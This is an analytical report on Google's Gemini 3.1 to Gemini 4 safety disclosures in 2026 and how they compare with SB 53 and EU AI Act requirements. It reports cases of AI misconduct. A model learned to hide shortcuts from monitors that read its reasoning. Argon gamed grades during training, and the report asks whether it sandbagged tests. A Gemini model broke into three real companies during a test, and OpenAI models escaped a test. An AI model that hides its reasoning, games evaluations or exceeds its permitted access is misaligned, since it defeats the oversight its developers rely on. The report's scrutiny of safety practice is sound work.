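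The AI research result is clearer because it includes numbers. The model's best-known success was speeding up a program that fine-tunes a language model. It cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. The card also gives Gemini 3 Pro's average, which Google had left out of its written results in November. A score of 1.27 is still below the alert threshold, so the threshold must be more than a quarter above the human reference score of 1. Google has not published the threshold, so the remaining margin is unknown.

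For manipulation, Google again reports an odds ratio without the share of people who changed their minds, and the card does not give the number of participants. On situational awareness, the model succeeded almost every time at three challenges, including "oversight frequency", that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google did not consider the alert threshold met because the model was inconsistent on the other challenges.

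The results for ordinary harmful content hardly changed from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. The table shows slightly worse results for text (0.10 percentage points) and across languages (0.11), and slightly better results for images (0.33). Zvi's description, "a wash", is more accurate than the claim in Google's summary that 3.1 Pro did better "across both safety and tone".

Zvi thought the severe-risk summary was far better than nothing but still "rather unacceptable" for what might be one of the world's most capable models, and he worried about the precedent. He also wrote that the model had reached several alert thresholds, but the card reports only the cyber one.

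### Methods from an older report

In the 3.1 Pro card, Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro framework report of November 2025 for details of its tests and safeguards. That report has no results for 3.1 Pro, and the card does not mention an updated edition. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report.

The older report explains what kinds of tests Google uses, and repeating that would add little if the tests were unchanged. But that report is from three months earlier, so it doesn't show which version of 3.1 Pro Google tested, how many attempts the model had or whether outside testers examined it. It also doesn't describe the additional cyber testing that Google said it had done on 3.1 Pro.

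The update was large enough to make a new framework report reasonable, and Google had the material for one because it had run the full evaluation. Google still gave readers less information about this model than about its less capable predecessor.

### The 3.1 Pro card against California's list

The table compares the 3.1 Pro card with the seven basic items and four risk summaries that SB 53 requires. "By reference" means the card refers readers to another document for the information. The table's entries are interpretations of the card's text, not findings about whether Google complied with the law.

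| SB 53 item | Status | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Present | Links to Google DeepMind's website |
| Way to contact the developer | Absent | No contact address or form |
| Model's release date | Absent | Only the month in which Google published the card |
| Supported languages | Absent | Results of multilingual tests, but no list of languages |
| Kinds of output | Present | Text |
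| Intended uses | Present | Agents, advanced coding, long documents or mixed media, and algorithm development |
| Restrictions and conditions | By reference | Links to the Gemini 3 Pro card and terms of service |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Present | A short account of the full evaluation |
| Results of those assessments | Present | A table with a verdict for each domain |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Absent | No mention of outside severe-risk testers |
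| Other steps taken under the framework | By reference | Link to the Gemini 3 Pro report for safeguards |

The card therefore includes five of the eleven items, covers two by reference and omits four. Three of the omitted items are basic facts that Google could add in a few words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), from the same month, gives its model's release month by labelling its date "Published / Model Release".

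The missing information about outside evaluators is more important. The card mentions specialist red teams "outside of the model development team", but these tested for ordinary harmful content, and nothing indicates that they came from outside Google. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes outside testing of Gemini 3 Pro, which doesn't count as testing of 3.1 Pro. If no outsiders tested the new model for severe risks, Google could fill the gap by saying so in one sentence.

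Google could have complied despite these omissions. SB 53 may not cover 3.1 Pro, or Google could have published the missing items elsewhere. For one of them, a contact page on its website might be enough. It is less clear whether the two items given by reference comply, because SB 53 does not address links to a document about another model.

### Links from card to card

Google uses links for much more than test methods. A reader who wants to know about the training data for Gemini 3.8 Flash has to follow links from its card through those for 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. Each card is easy to maintain because Google describes only what has changed, but readers can't learn from one card alone how Google trained the model.

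The chain also leads to a description of training data that may be out of date. Gemini 3 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The cards for 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash give a cutoff of March 2026, although Google adds for the last two that their knowledge of some subjects still ends in January 2025. Google must therefore have trained all three models on material that did not exist when it published the Gemini 3 Pro card in November 2025. This newer material may come from the same broad kinds of source, but none of the three cards describes it.

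Copied text has caused smaller errors. In the 3.1 Pro card, the results table compares the model with Gemini 3 Pro, but a footnote describes the tone score as a comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 3.7 Flash card has a similar mismatch. These errors do not affect the severe-risk verdicts, but they can leave readers unsure which models Google compared.

### Borrowed results

There are good reasons to reuse a stronger model's severe-risk results for a weaker one. If the stronger model has not reached a CCL, a model that is weaker in every relevant respect should not have reached it either. Repeating the full tests for a small model would also take a lot of work and delay its release.

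Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argues that Gemini 3 Flash was acceptable to release because it was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached no CCL. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a cheap model for tasks such as translation and classification, comparing it with the stronger 3.1 Pro. The reasoning is even more convincing in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), which covers a speech translation model.

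Google changed its argument in May. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) states that the model "excels at agents and coding" but that Google found no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance "with respect to Frontier Safety". It does not call the model less capable than 3.1 Pro, which would be easier to check. Ordinary benchmarks can show whether one model is generally weaker than another, but only tests relevant to severe risks can show whether a model that is better at some tasks has become more dangerous. Google refers to "our assessments" but does not publish them.

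By July, the Flash series had overtaken the Pro model on many tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) still calls 3.1 Pro "the most generally capable model", yet 3.6 Flash scores higher on every benchmark in the card's table.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 63.9% | 42.6% |
| DeepSWE (long software projects) | 49% | 12% |
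| SWE-Bench Pro (varied coding tasks) | 58.7% | 54.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| GDPVal-AA (professional work, rating) | 1421 | 965 |

The MLE-Bench result matters most because AI research is one of the framework's risk domains, and a lead of 21 percentage points looks like a material increase there. Google could answer that winning machine learning contests is far from automating a research team, and that 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold on RE-Bench, which is closer to real research. The verdict may be right, but the stated reason, that performance had not materially increased in any of the framework's domains, conflicts with the evidence in the card.

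Google also chose which benchmarks to include in the table, and none is a general test of biology or chemistry knowledge. The larger 3.1 Pro might still have been ahead on such a test. If so, 3.1 Pro's results could have been a sound basis for judging 3.6 Flash on CBRN risks, even though they were not a sound basis for judging it on AI research. Google could make its reasoning clearer by comparing the models separately for each risk.

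Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), published on the same day, uses almost the same wording, which is better supported here. Flash-Lite equalled or trailed 3.1 Pro on every benchmark it shares with the 3.6 Flash table except GDPVal-AA.

A less capable model can still be riskier in some ways, because capability tests do not measure how readily a model deceives people or how easily users can bypass its safeguards. Google retested each text model for ordinary harmful content, but the model cards that reuse severe-risk findings from other models do not report new tests for deception.

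### New tests for Gemini 3.7 Flash

Three weeks after 3.6 Flash, Google gave a Flash model in the series its own full evaluation for the first time. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the model reached no CCL or TCL but crossed the alert thresholds for both cyber attacks and CBRN risks. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor 3.1 Pro had crossed the CBRN threshold.

The CBRN finding came from expert red teaming. The model gave modestly more help than the web, and some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios. Google decided the model was below the CCL because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards some of the details.

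This reasoning depends on who the attacker is. An average can hide the few experts who succeeded, but if they succeeded only because they already knew what to ask, a less knowledgeable attacker might fail. The card does not give the number of experts, the scores or the share who succeeded. It also explains the TCL verdict by saying that the model lacks the depth needed to complete "priority harm journeys", which is hard to reconcile with the experts' success in both scenarios. The scenarios may have differed from those journeys, or Google may mean that the model could not complete the journeys without expert help.

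The result also casts doubt on the verdict Google reused for 3.6 Flash, the model it based 3.7 Flash on. The newer model may have crossed the threshold because of improvements in those three weeks. It scored 82.1% on LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, compared with 76.1% for 3.6 Flash. But 3.6 Flash may also have been close to the threshold, or past it, without Google running the tests that would have shown this. Or Google may have changed the scenarios or the threshold since February. Results for 3.6 Flash on the same tests would help settle the question, but the card doesn't include any.

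*Gemini 3.7 Flash* gives no scores for severe risks, so it is less informative about them than the 3.1 Pro card. Google left the details to a framework report, which it promised to publish "shortly" in an early version of the card and linked to in a later one. Unlike with Gemini 3 Pro, users had the model before they could read the evidence that it was safe to release, although the card already included information about both alert thresholds.

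The 3.7 Flash card was also the first of the nine to report results for TCLs, almost four months after Google had added these levels to its framework. Two weeks later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) stated that 3.1 Pro had not reached any TCL either. The 3.1 Pro card, published in February, could not have reported this because TCLs did not yet exist. Google may have reassessed the model privately, but it did not add the result to the card. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an update when Google added 3.8 Flash to the card's list of other models, but the severe-risk table still ended with the old misalignment CCLs.

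Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) returns to relying on an earlier model's results, in this case those for 3.7 Flash, and reports no new severe-risk tests. This is a weaker basis than it was for Gemini 3 Flash, because Google's assumption that new models will stay below a CCL until the next round of tests depends on the last tested model being below the alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash was not below it for either cyber or CBRN risks. Google had responded to the same problem with 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash by running extra cyber tests, though it published only the conclusions. The 3.8 Flash card mentions no extra tests in either domain and gives only Google's conclusion that the model was not materially more capable in them.

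## Gemini 4's staged release and longer safety report

Google gave selected cybersecurity organisations access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. It released the model generally on 13 October and published the model card and a Safety and Security Report the same day. The public therefore had the documents from its first day with the model, but the selected organisations had already had access for 13 days. The report covers far more than the one on Gemini 3 Pro and reaches a more serious conclusion, that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological and cyber critical capability levels (CCLs).

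### Early access for cyber defenders

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". According to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026), the only users outside Google at first were members of the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted cyber defenders early access to Google's models. The program had opened on 3 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 organisations had since joined, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. It is unclear how many of them used Argon in the first days.

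Fairwind members received a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, the protections that stop the model from helping with attacks. To find out whether a software flaw is dangerous, defenders may need to show that someone could exploit it, and a model with guardrails might refuse to help. Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*.

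*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026) reported that Google was withholding the model from the public "for now". *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reported that developers, businesses and consumers would get it later. Kavukcuoglu wrote that capabilities at this level required "a phased approach". According to Riley, Google was still strengthening its safeguards against cyber attacks and weapons development, and was taking part in the US government's voluntary pre-release review.

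After a 13-day wait, Kavukcuoglu (2026) opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October in a second post, *Gemini 4 Argon*. The page's title includes the words "for everyone", but consumers needed a paid product for access. Two hours later, Google published Dragan and Popa's safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

### The 13-day gap

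Google does not appear to have published a safety document with the first step of the release. Google DeepMind's index dates the latest version of the Argon card to 13 October, and there is no sign of an earlier version. The safety report's cover gives only the month.

| Model | Days from first outside access to first severe-risk results | Who had access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | The public |
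| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | Nobody, apart from probable leaderboard voters |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | Subscribers and selected partners, through Deep Think |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | Fairwind members |

Google published Argon's documents on time for its public release, but 13 days after the first outside organisations got access, a longer delay than for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Those 13 days were much less risky than the 34 days 2.5 Pro went without documents, because only a few hundred vetted organisations had access to Argon, while 2.5 Pro was available to hundreds of millions of free users.

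There is still a case for publishing some safety information at the first step. Most of the people a cyber attack would harm do not have access to the model. They depend on Google's vetting and on every member keeping attackers out of its account. Members also received the version with the fewest protections against cyber misuse. The safety report has a section on Fairwind and trusted access, but outsiders could not read it until almost two weeks after the arrangement began.

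Google may have needed the time to finish testing its safeguards, since it was still changing them. This would explain why the full report was not ready, but not why Google published no results. The Frontier Safety Framework calls for capability tests before a model's first external release, so Google should have had at least preliminary verdicts by 30 September. If Google had published those verdicts in a one-page card, outsiders would have known that the model might have reached two critical levels.

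The framework's exception for low-risk releases, such as access for a few trusted testers, fits Fairwind poorly. The programme had more than 650 members, although Google had vetted them all.

### Two readings of California's law

SB 53 does not count giving others access to a model as deployment if the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. Google's report was therefore 13 days late only if Fairwind mainly served some other purpose.

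On one reading, Google deployed Argon on 30 September. Fairwind members are companies and other organisations that protect computer systems, and they wanted the model for that work rather than to test it. Google also promoted Argon as a tool for finding and fixing security flaws. A security company that uses a model to look for flaws in its own software is using it in the ordinary sense, even if the company also tells Google how well the model performed.

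On the other reading, the first step was an evaluation, and deployment began on 13 October. Google described a phased release during which it was still improving its safeguards. Access was limited and brief, and members' experience could show Google how the model behaves in real security work. The law also exempts access given for a certain purpose, which could mean the purpose of the company giving access, rather than the recipients' purpose.

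The first reading fits the facts better. Members used a version without cyber guardrails, so Google could learn little from their work about how well those guardrails stop attackers. Google could still have learned which legitimate tasks the public version needed to allow, but this looks more like a by-product than the main reason for giving the model to hundreds of organisations. A court or the state's attorney general might disagree.

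Neither reading matters if Google trained Argon with 10^26 operations or fewer, because it then had no duty to publish a transparency report. If the law did apply on 30 September, a model card with short summaries of the risk assessments could have satisfied it with little extra work, and the longer report could have followed in October.

### Two readings of EU law

The AI Act's duties begin when a company first supplies a model commercially in the EU. When they began for Argon depends on where the model was supplied as well as for what purpose, and it is unclear whether any Fairwind member used it in the EU before 13 October.

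If one did, Google had arguably already placed Argon on the market. Fairwind's members include large commercial companies, and Google stood to gain customers from their early use. Google could reply that it was supplying a restricted version to partners before launch and that the commercial activity began when it started selling access.

Unlike California's rules, the Code of Practice sets its deadline for the Model Report sent to the AI Office. On the stricter reading, Google's report was due on 30 September. The longest extension, 15 business days, would have moved the deadline for the full version to 21 October, eight days after Google published the safety report. A company in Google's position could therefore have met the Code's timetable on either reading if it sent an interim report first and the AI Office accepted the delay.

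The public would not have received a safety document any sooner under the stricter reading either, because the Code sets no deadline for publishing the safety summary. The only public document due on 30 September would have been the summary of training content.

### What the new report covers

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long. It has the same domain-by-domain structure as the Gemini 3 Pro report and adds several kinds of assessment.

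| Subject | Gemini 3 Pro report | Argon report |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Described, without measured strength | Eight pages on tests of their coverage and resistance to jailbreaks |
| AI research | Scores on research tasks | A broad assessment of how far AI speeds up or automates AI development |
| Loss of control | Exploratory tests of stealth and situational awareness | CCL and TCL assessments, and an 11-page assessment of the overall risk |
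| Alignment | A few findings, mostly from outside testers | A separate assessment, including cheating and overreach |
| Outside testing | Short accounts within each domain | An overview, and a section for each misuse domain |

The safeguard tests fill the largest gap. A safeguard can fail because it does not recognise a type of dangerous request, or because a determined user finds a way around it. Google tested for both problems in cyber security and in chemical and biological harm. It also has a method for rating jailbreaks by severity, which is more informative than counting them because a jailbreak that gets a model to repeat textbook chemistry is much less serious than one that gets it to help with every step of an attack.

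Google ran these tests on its own protections. As with any red teaming, a failed attempt shows only that those testers did not succeed in the time they had, while real attackers can keep trying for months and share what they find. Still, Google had published no such measurements for its earlier models.

The chapter on loss of control takes up at least 30 pages. Google DeepMind's own misalignment tests for Gemini 3 Pro measured only whether the model had the skills to evade oversight. The new assessment also considers the overall risk that people lose control of the model. Google sets out its key assumptions in a separate section. This is good practice, because a conclusion about overall risk can be no more reliable than its assumptions, and critics can now dispute them one at a time.

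The report has 15 pages on harmful manipulation and seven on cyber attacks, although Google's conclusion about cyber attacks was more worrying. The difference may be harmless, because Google needs to withhold more detail about hacking than about persuasion, and it describes the cyber safeguards elsewhere in the report. But an outsider who wanted to check just one capability result would probably choose the cyber result.

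### Cyber and biological findings

Argon solved all 12 simulated attacks in Google's cyber tests, compared with five for the previous generation. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google had ruled out that the model had reached the CCL because it completed none of 13 simulated attacks in a similar test. Eleven months later, Google no longer had such evidence and did not rule out that Argon had reached the CCL.

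The earlier score of five is puzzling because Gemini 3 Pro, a previous-generation model, solved none of the attacks. The five must come from a later Gemini 3 model, from different or easier challenges, or from a better set-up that got more out of an old model. The change from 13 challenges to 12 suggests that Google revised the set. A rise from zero to 12 in less than a year would suggest that the danger grew much faster than a rise from five to 12 would, but readers cannot combine the old and new scores to find out which is closer to the truth.

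If the five solved attacks belong to a later Gemini 3 model, Google's cards for that series left out an important result, because those for 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash gave no cyber scores. A reader who knew of the zero result from November 2025 would have had no way of knowing that the margin was shrinking.

A perfect score also makes the test less useful for measuring further progress. It shows that Argon can complete these attacks, but not how much more it can do. A stronger successor would get the same score, so Google needs harder challenges. The result does not prove that Argon has reached the CCL, which concerns additional harm in the real world. Real organisations have staff who notice intrusions and change their defences, and attackers need targets, money and time as well as a capable model. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable verdict when a model has passed every test but the link between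 the tests and actual harm remains uncertain.

Google reached the same conclusion about biological weapons. It had last done so for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025, but later withdrew that warning. Gemini 3.7 Flash had crossed the CBRN alert threshold in August 2026. The Argon finding therefore continues a trend, although Google's changing definitions make the trend hard to measure.

The report assesses the CBRN TCL separately. But the TCL requires only significant harm, and it is hard to see how Google could rule that out if a model might cause severe harm.

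Google added a section on whether Argon recognised the CBRN tests as tests and deliberately did badly. A model can hide ability more easily than it can fake it, and hidden ability matters most when a company wants to clear a model. If Argon did hide some of its ability, its true level would be higher than its scores suggest, and "cannot rule out" could be too mild.

### Google's reasons for release

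Google had said that Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL, but it could not say the same of Argon. The case for the public release therefore depended on the safeguards being strong enough to make the remaining risk acceptable.

This is why Google held the public version back while it strengthened the protections, and why it devoted a chapter of the report to testing them. The protections include training the model to refuse, running checks while it answers, and monitoring accounts after launch. According to Riley, separate monitors also read the model's written reasoning and watch its actions, and can stop it if it goes beyond what the user intended.

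Google used a similar argument for Deep Think but did not publish the evidence. With Argon, outsiders can examine how Google tested the safeguards and decide whether those tests support the release.

Google removed the cyber guardrails for Fairwind members, so the safety of that release depends on who receives the model. Vetting is a sensible protection if the members are mostly established security organisations, which have much to lose from misuse. But it does not protect against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, and tests of the public version's cyber guardrails do not show that a version without them is safe. For this group, monitoring how members use the model would matter more than measuring how often Argon refuses.

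Another argument for the staged release is that, if models as capable as Argon will soon be widely available, defenders benefit from having a few weeks to find and repair flaws first. This argument depends on how fast they can make repairs. Thirteen days may be long enough to discover many flaws but is a short time to fix them, particularly in hospitals and other places that update their software slowly.

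Google's framework would also have let it take account of what rivals already offered, but Google could not easily have argued that Argon added little to what was available while advertising it as ahead of competing models. By VentureBeat's count, which Riley cites, Argon led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts. Few of those benchmarks measure how much a model helps attackers, so they do not settle whether Argon added to the danger.

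### AI research and alignment

Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but it found no significant acceleration of the research from end to end. Both can be true because speeding up one part of a project has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a research project's time and a model makes it five times faster. Coding then takes 6% of the original time and everything else still takes 70%, so the whole project is only about 1.3 times faster.

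By the same arithmetic, the finding could become outdated if models later speed up designing experiments and analyzing results as well. The remaining 70% would then shrink too, and the overall gain could rise quickly. The finding also depends on what Google counts as "significant".

This assessment is a clear improvement on the Gemini 3 Pro report, in which Google relied on benchmark scores alone. Google has direct evidence from its own staff, thousands of whom used Argon before its public release. In one of several projects Riley describes, Argon agents rewrote 32,000 lines of a video decoder, which now runs 2.7 times faster than the version they started from. In another, they helped to free more than 300 tebibytes of memory across Google's data centres. These projects are engineering, not AI research, but they are consistent with a model that can take over large pieces of technical work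 while people choose the goals.

Dragan and Popa reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to get a good grade without doing the task properly. The first result is somewhat reassuring. Outside testers had found Gemini 3 Pro prone to strategic deception in limited circumstances, but the two findings come from different tests, so they do not show that Argon is more honest.

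Dragan and Popa also disclosed that in one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had taught the model not to mention some of its behaviour, and Google gave this as an example of why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

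The episode matters for Argon's safeguards because some of the monitors depend on that reasoning. These monitors cannot detect a plan that the model never writes down, although monitors that check its actions might. Google had little to gain from publishing the figures, but other developers can learn from them.

The sections on outside testing address one of the main complaints about the Gemini 3 Pro report. Zvi had asked why Google did not name the testing institutions, and argued that known testers should be able to confirm the basic facts on release day, even if their detailed reports took longer. That is still a good standard for Argon, because an account of outside testing is most useful when the testers can publicly confirm that Google described their work fairly. A longer summary by Google cannot replace that confirmation, which matters particularly for the cyber safeguards because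 the public release depended on them.

### Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon

Google used a staged release again two weeks later. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced a stronger model on 28 October and described its cybersecurity abilities as state of the art. Only selected Fairwind members could use it at first, according to Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the general release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* on 10 November, after 13 days, the same gap as for Argon.

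| Model | First outside access | General release | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | Card and full report on 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 10 November | No technical report on 28 October; no card in Google's index by 5 November |
| Gemini 4 Neon | By 18 November | 18 November | Unclear |

Franzen noted that Google had not yet released a technical report on Carbon when it announced the model. Google DeepMind's index of model cards had an entry dated 5 November for another model but none for Carbon, so Fairwind members used Carbon for at least eight days before any card for it appeared there. It is unclear whether Google published a separate safety report with the general release.

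Carbon strengthens Google's case under SB 53 in one respect. Google said it would widen access after gathering feedback and improving the guardrails, which is closer to the law's exemption for evaluation than anything it said about Argon. But Google again said it planned to give the model to working defenders, and if every release that gathers feedback were exempt, the deadline would have little effect.

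Google could reasonably rely on some of Argon's results for Carbon. Because it could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological and cyber CCLs, it would already have to treat a stronger related model with the same caution, and new tests could hardly justify less. But if Google changed the guardrails between October and November, the safeguard measurements in the Argon report no longer describe the protections on Carbon. A more capable model can also do more damage each time a safeguard fails.

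Argon's results are an even weaker guide to Carbon's risks in AI research and loss of control. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 on its index of general ability and Argon 50. Google also wrote that its teams had seen Carbon "run for days". A model that can work longer without help can complete more of a research project and has more opportunity to do something nobody intended. Google would need new evidence to show that Carbon remained below the levels for these risks.

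Even a short model card would have been useful to the first users. Franzen reported that Carbon gave false answers more often than Argon when independently tested on factual knowledge. Model cards exist to disclose such limitations, and a defender who relies on the model's account of a security flaw would want to know about this one.

Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, eight days after Carbon's general release. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), which ranked it third overall, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It is unclear whether Neon has its own safety report. Google could not simply assume that a model ranked so high was weaker than those it had already tested, as it had with Gemini 3 Flash. Google DeepMind refers readers to its safety reports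 for full results, so any full evaluation of Neon or Carbon should come with a report. If Google reused Argon's results, it should at least explain why they still apply.

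## What regulators see and the public does not

The EU's AI Office should know much more about Gemini's risks than the public does, because companies that signed the Code of Practice must send it a full Model Report. California's authorities may know little more than the public. The state's transparency law, SB 53, requires companies to publish information about the models they release, and the confidential summaries they must regularly submit cover only the risks of using models inside the company.

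Google's Model Reports and its confidential summaries for California are not public, so outsiders can work out what the rules require but not what Google submitted.

### One cyber finding in four documents

In October 2026, Google disclosed that Gemini 4 Argon had solved all 12 simulated cyber attacks in its tests, and said it could not rule out that the model had reached the cyber CCL. The rules would have allowed Google to tell the public much less.

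| Document | Content on the cyber finding | What Google may leave out | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report | Score, methods, sample outputs and reasons for release | Passages that national security law requires it to redact | The AI Office |
| Published summary of the Model Report | High-level description of the result and the safeguards | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | The AI Office, by comparing it with the full report |
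| California's transparency report | Summary of the assessment and its result, if the risk meets the law's definition of catastrophic | Details that a summary can omit, and redactions on five grounds | The state's attorney general, by investigating |
| Summary for California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Only what concerns Google's own use of the model | Details that a summary can omit | Cal OES, but without the full assessment |

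The AI Office should receive the most information. Its staff could use the sample outputs to see how Argon carried out the attacks, and since August 2026 they have been able to evaluate models themselves if they doubt a score. They would find it harder to check a redaction made under national security law, because Google might not be allowed to explain it.

Google could reduce the finding to a sentence or two in the published summary. The AI Office would notice if the summary was misleading, but readers would not, and the Code does not require companies to mark what they have removed.

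California has stricter rules on redaction. According to the law's text in AGORA, a company may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

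The law requires only a summary, so Google could write that Argon had performed well and leave out the number of attacks Argon had solved. Google would have to justify blacking out that number, but not omitting it. No state agency automatically receives the unredacted version of a report. The attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was wrong.

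Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Thousands of Google employees used Argon before its public release, so a relevant assessment might cover whether the model could attack Google's systems or evade the company's monitors. It would not have to cover whether Argon helps outside hackers.

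Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn. If Google submits summaries every three months, a model could go from internal use to public release before Cal OES receives one that covers it. SB 53 also does not expressly allow the agency to demand the full assessment.

### Who can obtain the confidential documents

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to keep the information they obtain confidential. The article protects trade secrets, investigations and public security, among other things. It makes an exception when EU law permits disclosing a trade secret, for example to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

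People who live in the EU can still ask the Commission for documents it holds, including those from companies, under Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. It must refuse if disclosure would undermine public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies release. It can release part of a document, and anyone it turns down can ask it to reconsider and then go to the EU courts or the European Ombudsman.

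A request for a full Gemini Model Report would probably fail, but a request for the date on which the AI Office received the report on Argon would have a better chance, because a date reveals nothing useful to an attacker and hardly anything to a competitor. The date would also show whether Google had met the Code's deadline.

The Commission has already admitted that another company, OpenAI, failed to file a required report on an incident in May, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. But it has withheld more basic information, declining to say which versions of AI models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

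California's SB 53 leaves less room to argue for disclosure. It exempts the internal-use summaries, critical safety incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public records act, with no test of whether the public interest outweighs secrecy. Only Cal OES staff with a specific need to know may read reports on internal use. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

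From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report every year to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Those reports will be anonymised and aggregated, so even lawmakers may not learn from them whether an incident involved Google.

Google's own employees may be best placed to notice that a public document is misleading. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on any investigation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has launched a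 whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on AI models.

### Gemini's break-ins in May 2026

In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. According to Soares, it found information online and guessed login details that it believed the test allowed it to use. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Irregular, the security firm involved, told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached outside systems in its tests. Google was the last of the four to tell the public, on 18 September.

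Google had decided that the break-ins did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It published model cards for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash after learning of the break-ins but before disclosing them. Both cards give conclusions about cyber risk, but their readers did not know that a Gemini model had recently attacked real companies by mistake.

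SB 53 probably did not require Google to report the break-ins to the state. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

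Developers must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Gemini's break-ins caused injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale, or that the model deceived Google. Even if the law had required a report, the report would have been confidential.

The EU rules may have required Google to send the AI Office a report about Gemini, since the Commission said that an OpenAI incident that also began with a test should have been reported. In that incident, models escaped and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. It is unclear whether Google filed a report.

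Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing a model on the market. If Gori's doubts are justified, the AI Office may have the least power over a model during testing, when outsiders also know the least about it.

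### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Act's documentation duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage sets the limit for a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet. Its turnover is several hundred billion dollars, so the maximum fine would be several times $3 billion.

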